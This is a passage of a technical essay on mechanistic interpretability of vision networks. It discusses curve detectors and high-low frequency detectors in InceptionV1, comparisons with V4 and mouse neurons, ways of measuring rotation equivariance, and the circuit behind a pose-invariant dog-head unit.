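Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, gave the V4 shapes to AlexNet, one of the networks in which the OpenAI team later reported curve detectors. They showed white shapes on a black background to 22,096 units, and excluded those that responded to too few shapes to be comparable with V4 neurons. For the rest, they used the same kind of description as Pasupathy and Connor. It predicts that a piece of boundary with curvature c at angular position α excites the unit in proportion to

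exp(−(c − μ_c)² ÷ 2σ_c²) × exp(−(α − μ_α)² ÷ 2σ_α²),

where μ_c and μ_α are the unit's preferred curvature and position, and the two σ's set how much it tolerates departures from them.

The correlation between predicted and actual responses reached about 0.78 for the best-known examples in AlexNet and 0.80 for the best neuron in V4. Two controls suggest that correlations this high do not arise automatically. When Pospisil and colleagues shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, the correlation fell below 0.07 for 99% of units. In a copy of AlexNet with random weights, only about 14% of units exceeded 0.5.

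The convolutional layers also responded about as strongly to the shapes as to photographs, which is some evidence that drawings are a reasonable way to test early units. In the last layers, the range of responses to shapes was only a third to a half of that for photographs.

But a good fit to drawn shapes could be misleading. Unit 113 in AlexNet's second layer had a correlation of 0.78 and seemed to prefer a sharp point at the upper left. Pospisil and colleagues found that the photographs that excited it most contained lines at one orientation, whether or not these belonged to the boundary of an object. The pointed shapes had excited the unit because they had long edges at that angle. When the shapes were shifted by 13 pixels, the overall response was still 87% of its maximum, but the unit's preferences among the shapes were almost unrelated to its earlier ones. A researcher who tested the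 unit only with centred drawings would have mislabelled it.

Units in the middle layers passed this check more often. One responded to the lower borders of pale objects, especially dogs' paws, and another to upward points such as wolves' ears and steeples. For 3b:379, too, photographs and drawings suggest the same feature, which makes the evidence from drawn curves more convincing than it would be alone.

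The AlexNet study may also point to a cause of the wisps. As Pospisil and colleagues moved the shapes across the image, the consistency of the fourth layer's preferences rose and fell every 8 pixels, matching the grid spacing in an earlier layer. Positions in InceptionV1's mixed3b are also 8 pixels apart. When a drawn arc rotates, the way it falls on such a grid changes slightly. This could make the response change suddenly, although nobody has shown that it causes the wisps.

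### What a match with the brain shows

The journal eLife published the reviewers' objections to the AlexNet study alongside the paper. In a summary, the editor wrote that the study seemed bound "to work out the way that it did". The editor argued that evolution and training had each shaped a layered visual system to analyse natural images, so it was unsurprising that both systems represented the borders of objects. Convolutional networks are also designed to tolerate changes in position. On this view, finding some correspondence did not answer the interesting questions, which were how closely the whole range of units matches the range of neurons and what this reveals about the mechanism.

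Pospisil and colleagues replied that the two systems are less alike than this suggests. The monkeys grew up in a colony and had probably never seen most of the 1,000 categories. AlexNet has no feedback connections, never handles objects, and learned without being told where the objects' boundaries were. The copy with random weights had the same architecture but tolerated changes in position much less, so architecture alone did not explain the trained network's tolerance. They also pointed out that if the network had lacked some property of V4, critics could have called that unsurprising too, given how different networks and brains are.

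The reply about random weights is persuasive because it relies on a measurement rather than on what people should have expected. Still, the reviewers' point limits what the comparison can show about curve detectors. A match with V4 makes it more plausible that curves are useful for a visual system to represent, but it doesn't show that a particular unit represents them. A neuron and a unit could both respond to the same edges or texture, and both be mislabelled. Pospisil and colleagues themselves asked whether V4 neurons that seem tuned to curvature might also depend on the texture or colour of a few objects that matter to the monkey.

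### A feature nobody had guessed

Curves were an obvious feature to look for, and drawings might only confirm obvious ideas. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes a less intuitive feature. While cataloguing the early layers of InceptionV1, the researchers found 15 units in mixed3a that seemed to respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smoothness on the other. Fine detail has a high spatial frequency, meaning that brightness changes rapidly across the image, while a blurred background has a low one.

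The researchers had not expected such units. The idea came from the synthesised images, which kept the contrast in frequency even when the optimisation rewarded variety. Photographs supported it, such as one showing the sharp feathers of a hummingbird's head against a blurred background. The photographs also helped to rule out the possibility that the units simply detect the edges of objects, because some of the strongest responses came where the level of detail changed within a single object.

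The researchers drew stimuli only after this. Each image had a high-frequency pattern on one side and a low-frequency pattern on the other. They rotated the images through a full circle and varied the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the units covered all 360 degrees. The researchers found similar units about a third of the way through AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50.

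These drawings are a weaker test of the idea than the rounded corners were for the curve detectors. The two sides always differed in frequency, so the experiment could show how the response depends on that difference, but not whether the units would respond as strongly to other differences. It would be useful to also test two patterns of equal frequency running in different directions. If the boundary between them excited the units just as much, "texture-boundary detector" might be a better name.

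In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) recorded neurons while mice looked at 5,100 photographs, and trained a network to predict the responses. They used the network to make 20 images for each neuron that were as different from one another as possible but should all excite it strongly. When they showed these images to the mice, the neurons responded at about 75% of the level produced by their single best image, fairly close to the predicted 85%.

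In many neurons, one part of the receptive field needed a fixed pattern, while the other accepted different pieces of the same texture. The part that accepted variation preferred the higher frequency in 77% of a random sample of 1,200 neurons. Ding and colleagues compared this arrangement directly to the high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks.

They also took the outlines of birds from photographs and filled the bird and its background with stripes of varying width and direction. For 39% of the neurons, the stripes in the most exciting image differed between bird and background only in width. For 22%, they differed only in direction, and for 38%, in both. These figures come from the predictive network, because the researchers did not show the striped birds to the mice.

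The mouse neurons therefore resemble the InceptionV1 units only loosely. A preference for differences in frequency was common among the mouse neurons, whereas in InceptionV1 the researchers identified a distinct group of 15 units. Many of the mouse neurons also preferred a boundary where the direction of the stripes changed, which the researchers did not test with their drawings for InceptionV1. One part of the mouse receptive field required a particular pattern, while the units in InceptionV1 seem to combine general signals for high and low frequency. When the researchers tested those signals with drawings of single patches of texture, the responses depended on the frequency of the pattern but little on its direction.

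## What rotating and flipping an image can show

The evidence so far comes mostly from single units, especially 3b:379. The claim, however, is that a family of ten units responds to the same thing at different angles. The most direct test is to rotate an image that activates one unit and record how all ten respond.

### Invariance and equivariance

Let f be the function that a network, or part of one, computes from an image x. Let gx be the image after a transformation g, such as a rotation. The function is invariant to g if

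f(gx) = f(x),

which extends the earlier definition for a single unit to any function. It is equivariant if

f(gx) = g f(x),

where the g on the right is a matching change to the output. Transforming the image and then running the network gives the same result as running the network and then transforming the output. Invariance is the special case in which the matching change is no change at all, as Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, point out.

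Convolution is the standard example of equivariance. Positions in mixed3b are 8 pixels apart, so moving a photograph 8 pixels to the right moves each unit's map of responses one position to the right, except near the borders. Moving it 3 pixels doesn't correspond to a whole number of positions, so the equivariance is only approximate in that case.

No single curve detector is invariant to rotation, because different units respond as the arc turns, but the ten together can be equivariant.

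*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) applies the definition to an idealised version of the family. f(x) is the list of the ten units' responses at one position, and g rotates the image around that position by a multiple of 36 degrees. The matching change to the output moves each response to the unit whose preferred orientation is further round by the same angle.

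Suppose that the ten units are evenly spaced and that a patch contains an arc at 112 degrees. (The angle is the direction in which the arc bulges, measured anticlockwise from the right.) With invented responses, rotating the patch anticlockwise would have this effect:

| Rotation | 0° | 36° | 72° | 108° | 144° | 180° | 216° | 252° | 288° | 324° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 60 | 180 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
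| 36° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 180 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 72° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 180 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 180 | 90 |

Each column is a unit, labelled with its preferred orientation. Every row contains the same three positive numbers, but in different columns. Each row sums to 330, so a later unit that added all ten responses with equal weights would be invariant to these rotations.

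A rotation of 18 degrees doesn't fit this scheme, because no reordering of the old responses gives the new ones. The real units are unevenly spaced, so the same is true of nearly every rotation. A more general description uses a single tuning curve h that all the units share. If the arc starts at angle α and the image turns by φ, the unit with preferred orientation θᵢ should respond with

aᵢ ≈ h(α + φ − θᵢ).

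The units' tuning curves should then have the same shape and differ only in where they peak.

### Rotating photographs

The OpenAI team took photographs that excited a curve unit, rotated them, and plotted the responses of the whole family together. Each unit's response was roughly bell-shaped, with its peak at the unit's preferred orientation, and as one unit's response faded, the next unit's rose.

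The amount of overlap fits what the team found in unrotated photographs, where 3b:379's activation was near zero for some curves about 45 degrees from its preferred orientation. If each of the ten units responds to a range of about 90 degrees, their ranges add up to about 900 degrees. With evenly spaced units, two or three would respond to each orientation.

We can set out the argument from this experiment as follows:

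1. A photograph that excites unit A also excites unit B after a rotation equal to the difference between their preferred orientations.
2. The rotation changes the angle of everything in the photograph and nothing else.
3. Therefore, B responds to a rotated copy of something that was already in the photograph.
4. That something is also what excited A.
5. Therefore, A and B respond to rotated versions of the same thing.

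Step 4 doesn't follow from the earlier steps. In a photograph of a clock, for example, A might respond to the rim and B to one of the hands. Agreement across many different photographs makes this unlikely, because other round objects, such as balls and bowls, don't have hands.

Even if step 4 holds, the conclusion doesn't identify what the units respond to. Combing, meaning short lines perpendicular to an edge, rotates with the edge, just as the minute marks on a clock turn with its rim. If all ten units responded to combing whether or not the edge was bent, they would produce the same result. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a family of curve detectors from a family of combing detectors.

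The rotation result counts against explanations that depend on objects being the right way up. As Kvinge and colleagues remark, ImageNet contains very few upside-down dogs or vehicles. Suppose one unit had learned to detect the tops of archways and another the bottoms of bowls. Their dataset examples would contain arcs at opposite angles, like those of two curve detectors. But an upside-down photograph of an archway should not excite the bowl unit, because it does not show a bowl. The same reasoning applies to a unit that depends on light falling from above.

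The shape of the tuning curve also helps to exclude line detectors. A straight line looks the same after half a turn, so a line unit should have two equal peaks 180 degrees apart. Olah and colleagues found families in InceptionV1 that repeat in this way, and units for hatched textures that repeat every 90 degrees. The curve units in 3b have one peak per full turn. But a border between a dark side and a light side also looks the same only after a full turn, so excluding detectors of such borders requires testing with the colours swapped.

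The family result also makes Cammarata's labels more useful. He labelled patches for 3b:379 alone, and his findings extend to the other nine units only if those units are rotated copies of it. Because the team chose photographs that excited a unit, the experiment is weaker evidence that the copies match in their weak responses. Rotating the "unrelated" patches that weakly excited 3b:379 would test this. If the rotated patches also excited the neighbouring units, the family might share a second function; otherwise, the weak responses would more likely be noise or a quirk of 3b:379.

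### Side effects of rotating an image

Step 2 of the argument is only approximately true. A quarter turn moves every pixel exactly onto another pixel's place, but at other angles the software has to interpolate new pixel values from neighbouring ones, which blurs fine detail. Rotating a rectangular picture also leaves empty corners in its frame, and whatever fills them meets the picture along straight edges that turn with it.

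The edges are a greater concern, because they turn with the picture and could excite one unit after another. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* avoids them by applying a circular mask to every image. For 3b:379, another solution is to rotate the photograph around the centre of the unit's receptive field. The field is a square 91 pixels wide, so its corners are about 64 pixels from its centre, and no filling enters it if the centre is at least 65 pixels from every border of the photograph.

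Blur measurably affects other systems. *RaCo* (2026) presents a program for finding matching points in two photographs. It reports that such programs often do best at multiples of 90 degrees, because interpolation artefacts vanish at those angles and because developers often train the programs on quarter turns.

Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured the damage from rotation without a network by comparing images of digits with their rotated copies. On a scale from 0 (no damage) to 1, the damage was zero at quarter turns and about 0.0001 at the other angles they tested. But their measure is insensitive to lost detail. When they coarsened a network's output carelessly, the true equivariance error rose by 62% but the measure hardly changed. So the low figure doesn't show that blur is harmless to curve units, whose responses can change greatly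 after barely visible changes to a drawing.

The network also introduces errors. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) traces many of them to aliasing, the false patterns that appear when a layer samples its input too coarsely. So even a perfectly rotated photograph would produce slightly mismatched responses.

Rotating a photograph by some angle and then back again would show how much interpolation affects the responses, since any change must come from interpolation. Another control would be to use only quarter turns, which need no interpolation, and compare units whose preferred orientations are 90 degrees apart. Blur is a poor explanation for the main result, though, because it would weaken responses without making the units respond one after another in order of preferred orientation.

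### Flipping an arc

Flipping offers another test, which nobody appears to have published for the curve units. It relies only on the geometry of an arc. A horizontal flip swaps left and right, so an arc that bulges towards angle p ends up bulging towards 180 − p. An arc of a circle is symmetrical about the line along which it bulges. The flipped arc is therefore identical to the original arc rotated by

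(180 − p) − p = 180 − 2p degrees.

The flip moves the arc from 112 degrees to 68 degrees, as a 44-degree clockwise rotation would. In the invented example, the units at 36, 72 and 108 degrees would now respond with 90, 180 and 60. A family that responds only to arcs should give these values after either the flip or the matching rotation.

Olah and colleagues describe a similar equivalence for units that detect one hue on one side of a patch and the opposite hue on the other. Moving every hue halfway round the colour wheel swaps the two hues, as does rotating the patch by 180 degrees.

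If the curve units responded differently to the flip and the rotation, they would have to be sensitive to something besides the arc. They might be sensitive to a detail that differs from its mirror image, such as the slant of a rope's strands, which a flip reverses relative to the curve and a rotation does not. They could also be sensitive to whether the photograph is the right way up, because the flip keeps it upright and the rotation does not.

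One could separate these explanations by reflecting the patch across the arc's line of symmetry. This leaves the arc unchanged, so all ten responses should stay the same. For an arc that bulges straight up, the reflection is an ordinary horizontal flip, which needs no interpolation and keeps the scene upright. A changed response would therefore suggest that the response depends on handedness or on the arrangement of the surroundings.

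Real arcs are rarely perfectly circular or centred in the patch, so the test would need many photographs. It also wouldn't settle the question of combing, because lines perpendicular to the curve have no handedness.

No rotation turns an S-shaped curve into its mirror image, so a full set of S-curve detectors needs mirrored copies as well as rotated ones. Rotating a photograph should never shift the response from an S-curve detector to a mirrored one. Olah and colleagues found mirrored pairs of units for S-curves, for dog snouts, and for a person beside an animal. In the middle layers, mirrored pairs become common and rotated copies become rarer. This makes sense if the units reflect what photographs contain, because dogs face both left and right but are seldom upside down.

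Researchers who combine flips and rotations have to keep track of the order, because the two operations do not commute, as Dieleman, De Fauw and Kavukcuoglu warn in *Exploiting Cyclic Symmetry in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016). Rotating the arc at 112 degrees by 36 degrees and then flipping it gives an arc at 32 degrees, while flipping it first gives one at 104 degrees.

### Gaps and echoes

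The real family of curve detectors doesn't fully satisfy the definition of equivariance, because its preferred orientations leave gaps. The OpenAI team plotted the units' responses to drawn curves, arranging them around a circle by orientation. The plot for 3b has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. When an arc rotates into a gap, the total response falls because no detector fully takes over from the previous one.

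The two-direction units that partly cover the gaps in orientation are not rotated copies of the ten curve detectors, because their tuning curves have a different shape. The additional detectors from *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* fill several gaps when tested on the same kind of drawings, so the network may represent these orientations without a dedicated unit for each.

The team called the weak responses of lower-layer curve units to curves facing the opposite way "echoes". Echoes are compatible with equivariance. If every unit in a family has one, the shared tuning curve h has a second, smaller bump (mathematically, a component that repeats every half-turn), and rotating the image still shifts the responses from unit to unit in the right order. But echoes make each response a less reliable sign of which way a curve faces, so a family can pass the rotation test and still be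 less selective than its name suggests.

### A network with built-in rotations

Olah and colleagues also used ImageNet to train a network based loosely on InceptionV1. Half of its units were equivariant, meaning that each had to come in 16 rotated copies, and the other half were invariant to rotation.

At the level of mixed3b, the equivariant half included counterparts of several families in InceptionV1, including units for curves, object boundaries, fur that parts in a particular direction, and "divots", which are sharp curves that stick out. The researchers regarded this as a successful prediction, because if curve detectors are a natural family of rotated features, a network that has to learn such families should learn that one.

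The design guaranteed the rotated copies, so the only evidence here is that training used some of those places for curves. This evidence would be stronger if people who didn't know the prediction had matched the units between the two networks. The network's accuracy was also "abysmal", which the researchers attributed to making no effort to tune it. The network may be a poor guide to what a good classifier needs, but the result suggests that curve units are easy to learn.

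This network could also help calibrate the rotation test. Its copies match by design, so any mismatch between their responses to rotated photographs would show how much error to expect from interpolation and coarse sampling alone.

### Measuring equivariance across whole networks

Finding families by eye is slow, so researchers have tried to measure equivariance automatically. Kvinge and colleagues average the distance between f(gx) and g f(x) over many images and transformations, so a score of zero means perfect equivariance. They trained ten ordinary convolutional networks on randomly rotated digits, and each classified more than 98% of the test images correctly. Apart from a small jump at the start, the hidden layers did not become more equivariant during training. The networks seemed to achieve invariance in the final layers.

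This need not conflict with how the curve detectors behave, because the measure compares each channel only with itself. When an image is rotated, a different unit in the curve family responds, and the measure would count that as an error.

*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* describes a preliminary search for families of this kind in versions of AlexNet trained on digits. The search found no sign that training produced filters that were quarter-turn copies of one another. This is weak evidence about InceptionV1, which was trained on photographs from a thousand categories and where the copies are inexact and not all a quarter turn apart.

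In the same experiments, networks with random weights gave more invariant predictions than trained ones, probably because they hardly reacted to the input. Units that never respond would also pass any test of equivariance, so passing means little unless the units also respond strongly to something.

Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, allow for responses that pass between channels. For channel c and rotation g, their score is

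max over c′ of S(f(gx)_c, g f(x)_c′),

where S is the correlation between two maps of responses. The score is high if any channel c′ in the layer, once its map is rotated, matches what channel c does on the rotated image. They measure invariance separately, by comparing channel c with itself.

In the early and middle layers of a small network trained on digits, rotation equivariance was much higher than invariance. The early parts of six large ImageNet networks, including InceptionV1's successor Inception-v3, also had more equivariance than invariance. Families of rotated units would produce this pattern, which suggests that the curve detectors are not an isolated case.

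Bruintjes and colleagues also tested what increases learned equivariance. Adding rotated digits to the task made little difference before the last layers. Altering the training images at random (data augmentation) increased equivariance to shifts, both with random crops and with a mixture of changes called RandAugment. Smaller networks were more equivariant than larger ones, which fits the idea that reusing one feature in several versions uses limited capacity efficiently. The formula takes the best match among a layer's channels, and wider layers have more channels, so chance alone should have made the larger networks look more equivariant.

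The score works only for quarter turns, so it is poorly suited to the curve detectors. In an evenly spaced family of ten, no detector has a partner exactly 90 degrees away. The closest are 72 and 108 degrees away, so even a perfect family would score below the maximum.

Newer measures avoid matching individual channels. In *SEIS*, Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026) measure how well a linear function can relate a layer's responses to an image and to its transformed copy. In the network ResNet-18, their equivariance score was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while invariance rose from about 0.11 to 0.34. Augmentation raised both scores in the deeper layers. But Schlesinger and colleagues found that the equivariance score drops when a rotation mixes channels as well as moving responses around the image, as happens with a family of curve detectors.

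Schlesinger and colleagues start from a weaker requirement. If a layer is equivariant, its responses to an image and to the rotated image must determine each other. One can test this without knowing how the responses ought to change. For responses X and Y, the normalised mutual information

2 I(X; Y) ÷ (H(X) + H(Y))

must equal 1, where H measures how much information each set contains and I how much they share. They checked this on all 65,536 black-and-white images of 4 by 4 pixels. A filter that treats all four directions alike scored 1 at every quarter turn. A filter for left-right edges scored 0.195 after a quarter turn but 1 after a half turn, which merely reverses the sign of its output.

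A perfect score is necessary for equivariance but not sufficient. If every image produces a unique response, the score is 1 even when the experimenter pairs the images at random. Real layers come close to this, so the researchers test them with the similarity measure they applied to the rotated digits. Neither measure can show that a layer contains a family of rotated units, because a layer that only copied the pixels would also pass.

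Which type of network appears more equivariant can depend on how equivariance is measured. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) cites earlier work in which transformers, a different type of network, became more equivariant than convolutional networks after training with augmentation. Bruintjes and colleagues compared six networks and found less rotation equivariance in the intermediate layers of the two non-convolutional ones, one of which was a transformer. After the final pooling step, however, the transformer had the most rotation equivariance of the six.

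A better, more specific score for the ten curve detectors would be the correlation between aᵢ(x) and aⱼ(Rx) for each of the 45 pairs, computed over a large random sample of patches, where R is the rotation between the two preferred orientations. Shuffling the patches would show what score to expect by chance. The OpenAI team presented its rotation results as plots and did not report such a score. Olah and colleagues warn that one unit in a family may be wired slightly differently or have a small exception. Such a unit would stand out because all nine of its correlations would be low.

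## A dog-head unit that responds in several poses

A curve detector has to recognise a simple shape at one angle. Later layers of InceptionV1 contain units for objects, whose appearance changes in more complicated ways. *Zoom In* describes a unit that Olah and colleagues called a pose-invariant dog head detector, because it responds to heads facing either left or right. InceptionV1 has many units for parts of dogs, presumably because about a hundred of its 1,000 categories are dog breeds.

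### Head, snout or fur

In his 2020 talk, Olah asked how anyone could know that unit 4b:409 detects dog heads. He said it might instead detect snouts and have a large receptive field, or detect a fur texture that occurs only on heads.

Photographs alone can hardly rule out either alternative. The unit is in mixed4b, two modules after mixed3b, where the receptive field can be up to 235 pixels wide. (The pooling after mixed3b adds 16 pixels to the earlier 91, and the 5×5 filters of the next two modules add 64 each.) This is wider than the 224-pixel input image, so a crop the size of the receptive field may show the whole dog, whichever part of it excites the unit. Nearly every dog's head has both a snout and head fur, so the unit would respond to much the same photographs under all three hypotheses.

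Olah addressed this with feature visualisation. The synthesised image combined a snout, eyes and fur in a global structure, which he described as "something more like a dog head". This is good evidence against a pure snout detector, because adding eyes would not have helped gradient ascent increase such a unit's activation. As with the curve units, though, the image doesn't show how much each part contributes.

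Olah and colleagues also admitted that the synthesised image for the pose-invariant unit has impossible geometry. We would expect this if a single image had to combine several poses, but also if the unit responded to the parts regardless of their arrangement.

Covering the snout, the eyes and the fur in turn would be a more direct test. Covering the snout should stop a snout detector from responding, partly reduce a head detector's response, and hardly affect a fur detector. Olah and colleagues suggested testing the unit with a 3D model of a dog's head rendered from different angles. But they thought such methods took a lot of effort for abstract features, and expected it to be easier to use the unit's circuit, meaning the earlier units that feed into it and the weights between them.

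### Two pathways and a union

Over three of the circuit's four layers, InceptionV1 has two mirrored pathways of units, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step. The final units receive positive weights from both pathways, so they respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues called this pattern "unioning over cases".

The weights also depend on position. Some units in the pathways respond to a head with a neck, and their weights for the head are positive only on the side where the head should be. At the union, the regions of positive weight extend from the centre in opposite directions for the two kinds of head, so the snouts can meet at the same point. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah and colleagues use this step as an example of weights that flip when the feature flips.

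A simplified calculation shows what the inhibition does. Let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, and let each layer replace them with

max(0, l − mr) and max(0, r − ml),

where m is the strength of the inhibition. The final unit adds the two results. Suppose that m is 0.5 and that a left-facing head at first gives ambiguous evidence, with l = 1 and r = 0.6. One layer changes these to 0.7 and 0.1, and the next to 0.65 and 0. The circuit has settled on "left" and kept most of the response.

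Now suppose there are two heads, one facing each way, so that l = r = 1. Each layer halves both numbers, so after three layers each is 0.125. The final unit responds with 0.25, although either head alone would have produced 1. Olah and colleagues noted that the circuit has some properties of XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. In the real network, the effect would depend on how close together the heads were, because the weights cover only a limited area.

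InceptionV1 could have achieved the same invariance more cheaply. A unit could add up the evidence for eyes, fur and a snout without regard to where they are. It would respond to heads facing either way because both contain the same parts. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had found the more sophisticated design. The two designs predict different responses to some images:

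| Test image | Two pathways and a union | Unordered collection of parts |
|---|---|---|
| One head, flipped left to right | Little change | Little change |
| One head with its parts scrambled | Large fall | Little change |
| Two heads close together, facing opposite ways | Well below the sum of the responses to each head alone | Close to that sum |

Flipping the head tests pose invariance but can't distinguish the designs. A good control for the two-head test would be a pair of heads facing the same way. If the response also fell for that pair, the cause would probably be crowding rather than inhibition between the pathways.

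The actual unit may fall between the two columns. Olah and colleagues noted that parts of heads also affect the later units through more direct routes that bypass the left and right pathways. How far the response should fall when the parts are scrambled depends on how much of it comes through each route, which they did not say.

### Whether a network needs the arrangement of parts

The unordered design is a serious alternative because it works well on ImageNet. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNets, networks that score each small patch of a photograph separately and then average the scores, so the result doesn't depend on how the patches are arranged. With patches 17 pixels wide, the right category was among a BagNet's five best guesses for 80.5% of images, about the same as AlexNet. This rose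 to 87.6% with patches 33 pixels wide.

Some of the local features that BagNets used were not part of the object. The networks often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for the camera.

Brendel and Bethge also tested an ordinary network, VGG-16, on photographs they had scrambled in a way that roughly preserved local features. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. When parts of an image were more than 30 pixels apart, the effect on VGG-16 of covering them all was nearly the sum of the effects of covering each one alone, as it would be in a BagNet. Deeper networks showed more interaction between distant parts.

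These results make it less likely that InceptionV1 needed to learn how the parts of a dog's head are arranged in order to classify ImageNet images. It may still have learned this, since training can produce a more elaborate solution than the task requires.

A newer test measures sensitivity to arrangement without damaging the picture. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), Doshi, Konkle and colleagues used an image generator to make sets of 16 square patches. Each set forms one object, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different object, such as an elephant, in another. A network scores a point only if it recognises both. With nine categories, guessing would succeed about once in 81 attempts.

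BagNets scored between 1% and 6%, and ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, scored 17%. A transformer trained on labelled images scored 24%. Another of similar design, trained to match images with text, scored 78%, although the two were about equally accurate on ImageNet. Some current vision networks therefore depend heavily on arrangement, but they can't be identified from their accuracy on ordinary photographs.

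InceptionV1 is closer to ResNet-50 than to the best of these networks, so it would probably score poorly. A poor score would not refute the two-pathway account, because a unit in the middle of a network can be sensitive to arrangement even if the final decision depends mostly on texture. The same kind of image would be a good test of 4b:409 itself. One could arrange the same patches as a dog's head and then as another object, and compare the unit's responses.

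*Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* (Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence about single units in AlexNet. It examines units that respond alike to mirrored views of an object, such as the left and right profiles of a face, but differently to other views. The researchers removed all but the quarter of the pixels that contributed most to the responses, then shuffled the pieces that were left. The units largely kept their preferences among the views. For these units, the presence of certain local features mattered much more than their arrangement.

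Farzmahdi and colleagues explained this invariance without separate left and right pathways. Suppose that the maps of responses in a convolutional layer, f(x), are equivariant to a flip g. If the next layer applies a function h that ignores position, such as an average over the map, then

h(f(gx)) = h(g f(x)) = h(f(x)),

and the result is invariant. When they replaced AlexNet's first fully connected layer with a plain average, the result was very similar.

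So a network can become invariant to flips in at least two ways, and a flip test alone can't show which one it uses. The AlexNet result doesn't show which applies to InceptionV1's dog-head units, which are in convolutional layers that preserve position. The shuffling experiment also compared the pattern of responses across views, which could have stayed the same even if the units responded more weakly overall.

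### Removing a right-facing unit

Olah reported in his talk that removing a detector for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify animals that face right. He offered this result as one answer to the question of how researchers know they are not fooling themselves.

If the result is sound, it is hard to reconcile with a purely unordered design, where removing a detector of eyes or fur should harm the recognition of animals facing either way. Errors mainly on right-facing animals suggest that the network handles the two directions separately, and that the more direct routes can't fully make up for the loss.

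But the published account is a single line on a slide. It doesn't give the number of images, the error rates before and after the removal, or the categories the network chose instead. It also gives no figures for left-facing animals, which are needed to check whether removing the unit made the network worse at everything.

A good control would be to test each photograph in both directions. The measure of interest is

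(fall in accuracy when the animals face right) − (fall in accuracy when the same photographs are flipped).

The value would be near zero if the removal caused only general damage, and clearly positive if the two-pathway account is right. The account also predicts that some left-facing units will respond more strongly after the removal, because they have lost a source of inhibition. Even a convincing result would not show whether the removed unit detected the head, the neck or the combination.

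Olah and colleagues planned to test their theory of the circuit in a later article by editing the circuit's weights, but the Circuits series does not include such an article.

### Many views or many meanings

Olah and colleagues called a unit "multifaceted" if it responds to several different cases. The term covers both the pose-invariant dog-head unit, which responds to different views of a dog's head, and polysemantic units such as 4e:55, which respond to unrelated things.

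The circuit doesn't show whether a unit is pose-invariant or polysemantic. Unit 4e:55 could receive positive weights from one pathway for cat faces and another for the fronts of cars, and that would also be a union over cases. We call the dog-head unit pose-invariant rather than polysemantic because we already know that dogs facing left and dogs facing right are the same sort of object.

We might try to avoid relying on this knowledge by asking whether a simple transformation turns one case into the other. Flipping a photograph turns a left-facing dog into a right-facing one, but no comparable operation turns a cat into a car. This clue is useful but not sufficient, because a flip also turns a p into a q, which is a different letter.

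Farzmahdi and colleagues showed that a network's training task can determine whether it responds similarly to mirrored views. They trained two networks of the same design on the same photographs of house numbers, half of them flipped. One network had to give a flipped 7 the same label as a normal 7, and the other had to treat it as a separate category. Only the first responded similarly to mirrored views of faces, though neither had been trained to recognise faces.

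By this standard, left-facing and right-facing dogs belong together in InceptionV1 because ImageNet gives them the same labels. Cats and cars have different labels, so later layers must use other units to separate them when 4e:55 responds. This suggests a test that doesn't depend on whether a person finds the cases similar. There is reason to call a unit multifaceted if later layers use its response in the same way whichever case caused it, and polysemantic if they have to separate the cases.

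The test could give an intermediate answer, because a later unit might use the direction of the head for some other purpose. Olah and colleagues also found a car detector in mixed4c, and the next layer spreads its signal over several units that mainly detect dogs. The test could show that such a unit responds to dogs in every pose but is still polysemantic, because it also responds to cars.

### Turning the head in depth

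Flipping a picture only rearranges its pixels. When a dog turns its head, some parts disappear and others come into view, so a single photograph doesn't contain the information needed to show the head from its new angle. Invariance to this change, called rotation in depth, is much more demanding than invariance to a flip.

Farzmahdi and colleagues measured the difference by showing AlexNet 3D objects from nine angles, from one profile to the other in steps of 22.5 degrees. For each layer, they made a table of how much the responses to each pair of views differed. They correlated this table with a copy in which each view was swapped with its mirror image. For faces, animals and several other kinds of object, the correlation was below 0.1 in the convolutional layers and rose above 0.6 in the first fully connected layer. But the responses still distinguished a profile from a frontal view.

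Three face-processing regions in the macaque brain show a similar progression. Neurons in the first respond to particular views of a face, neurons in the second respond similarly to mirror-image views, and neurons in the third respond to a face's identity largely regardless of the view. Invariance to mirroring seems to be a stage on the way to invariance to rotation in depth, at least in this system. A circuit with a left and a right pathway is therefore not enough to show that a unit is "pose-invariant".

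Whole networks of that period handled rotation in depth poorly. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested Inception-v3 on 3D models of 30 objects, mostly vehicles. It recognised 83% of images of the objects from common angles. With random rotations and positions, its median accuracy was 3%. This figure exaggerates the effect of rotation, because many of the objects were also far away and most correct answers were for nearby ones. But turning an object 8 to 10 degrees from a pose that the network recognised could be enough to cause an error.

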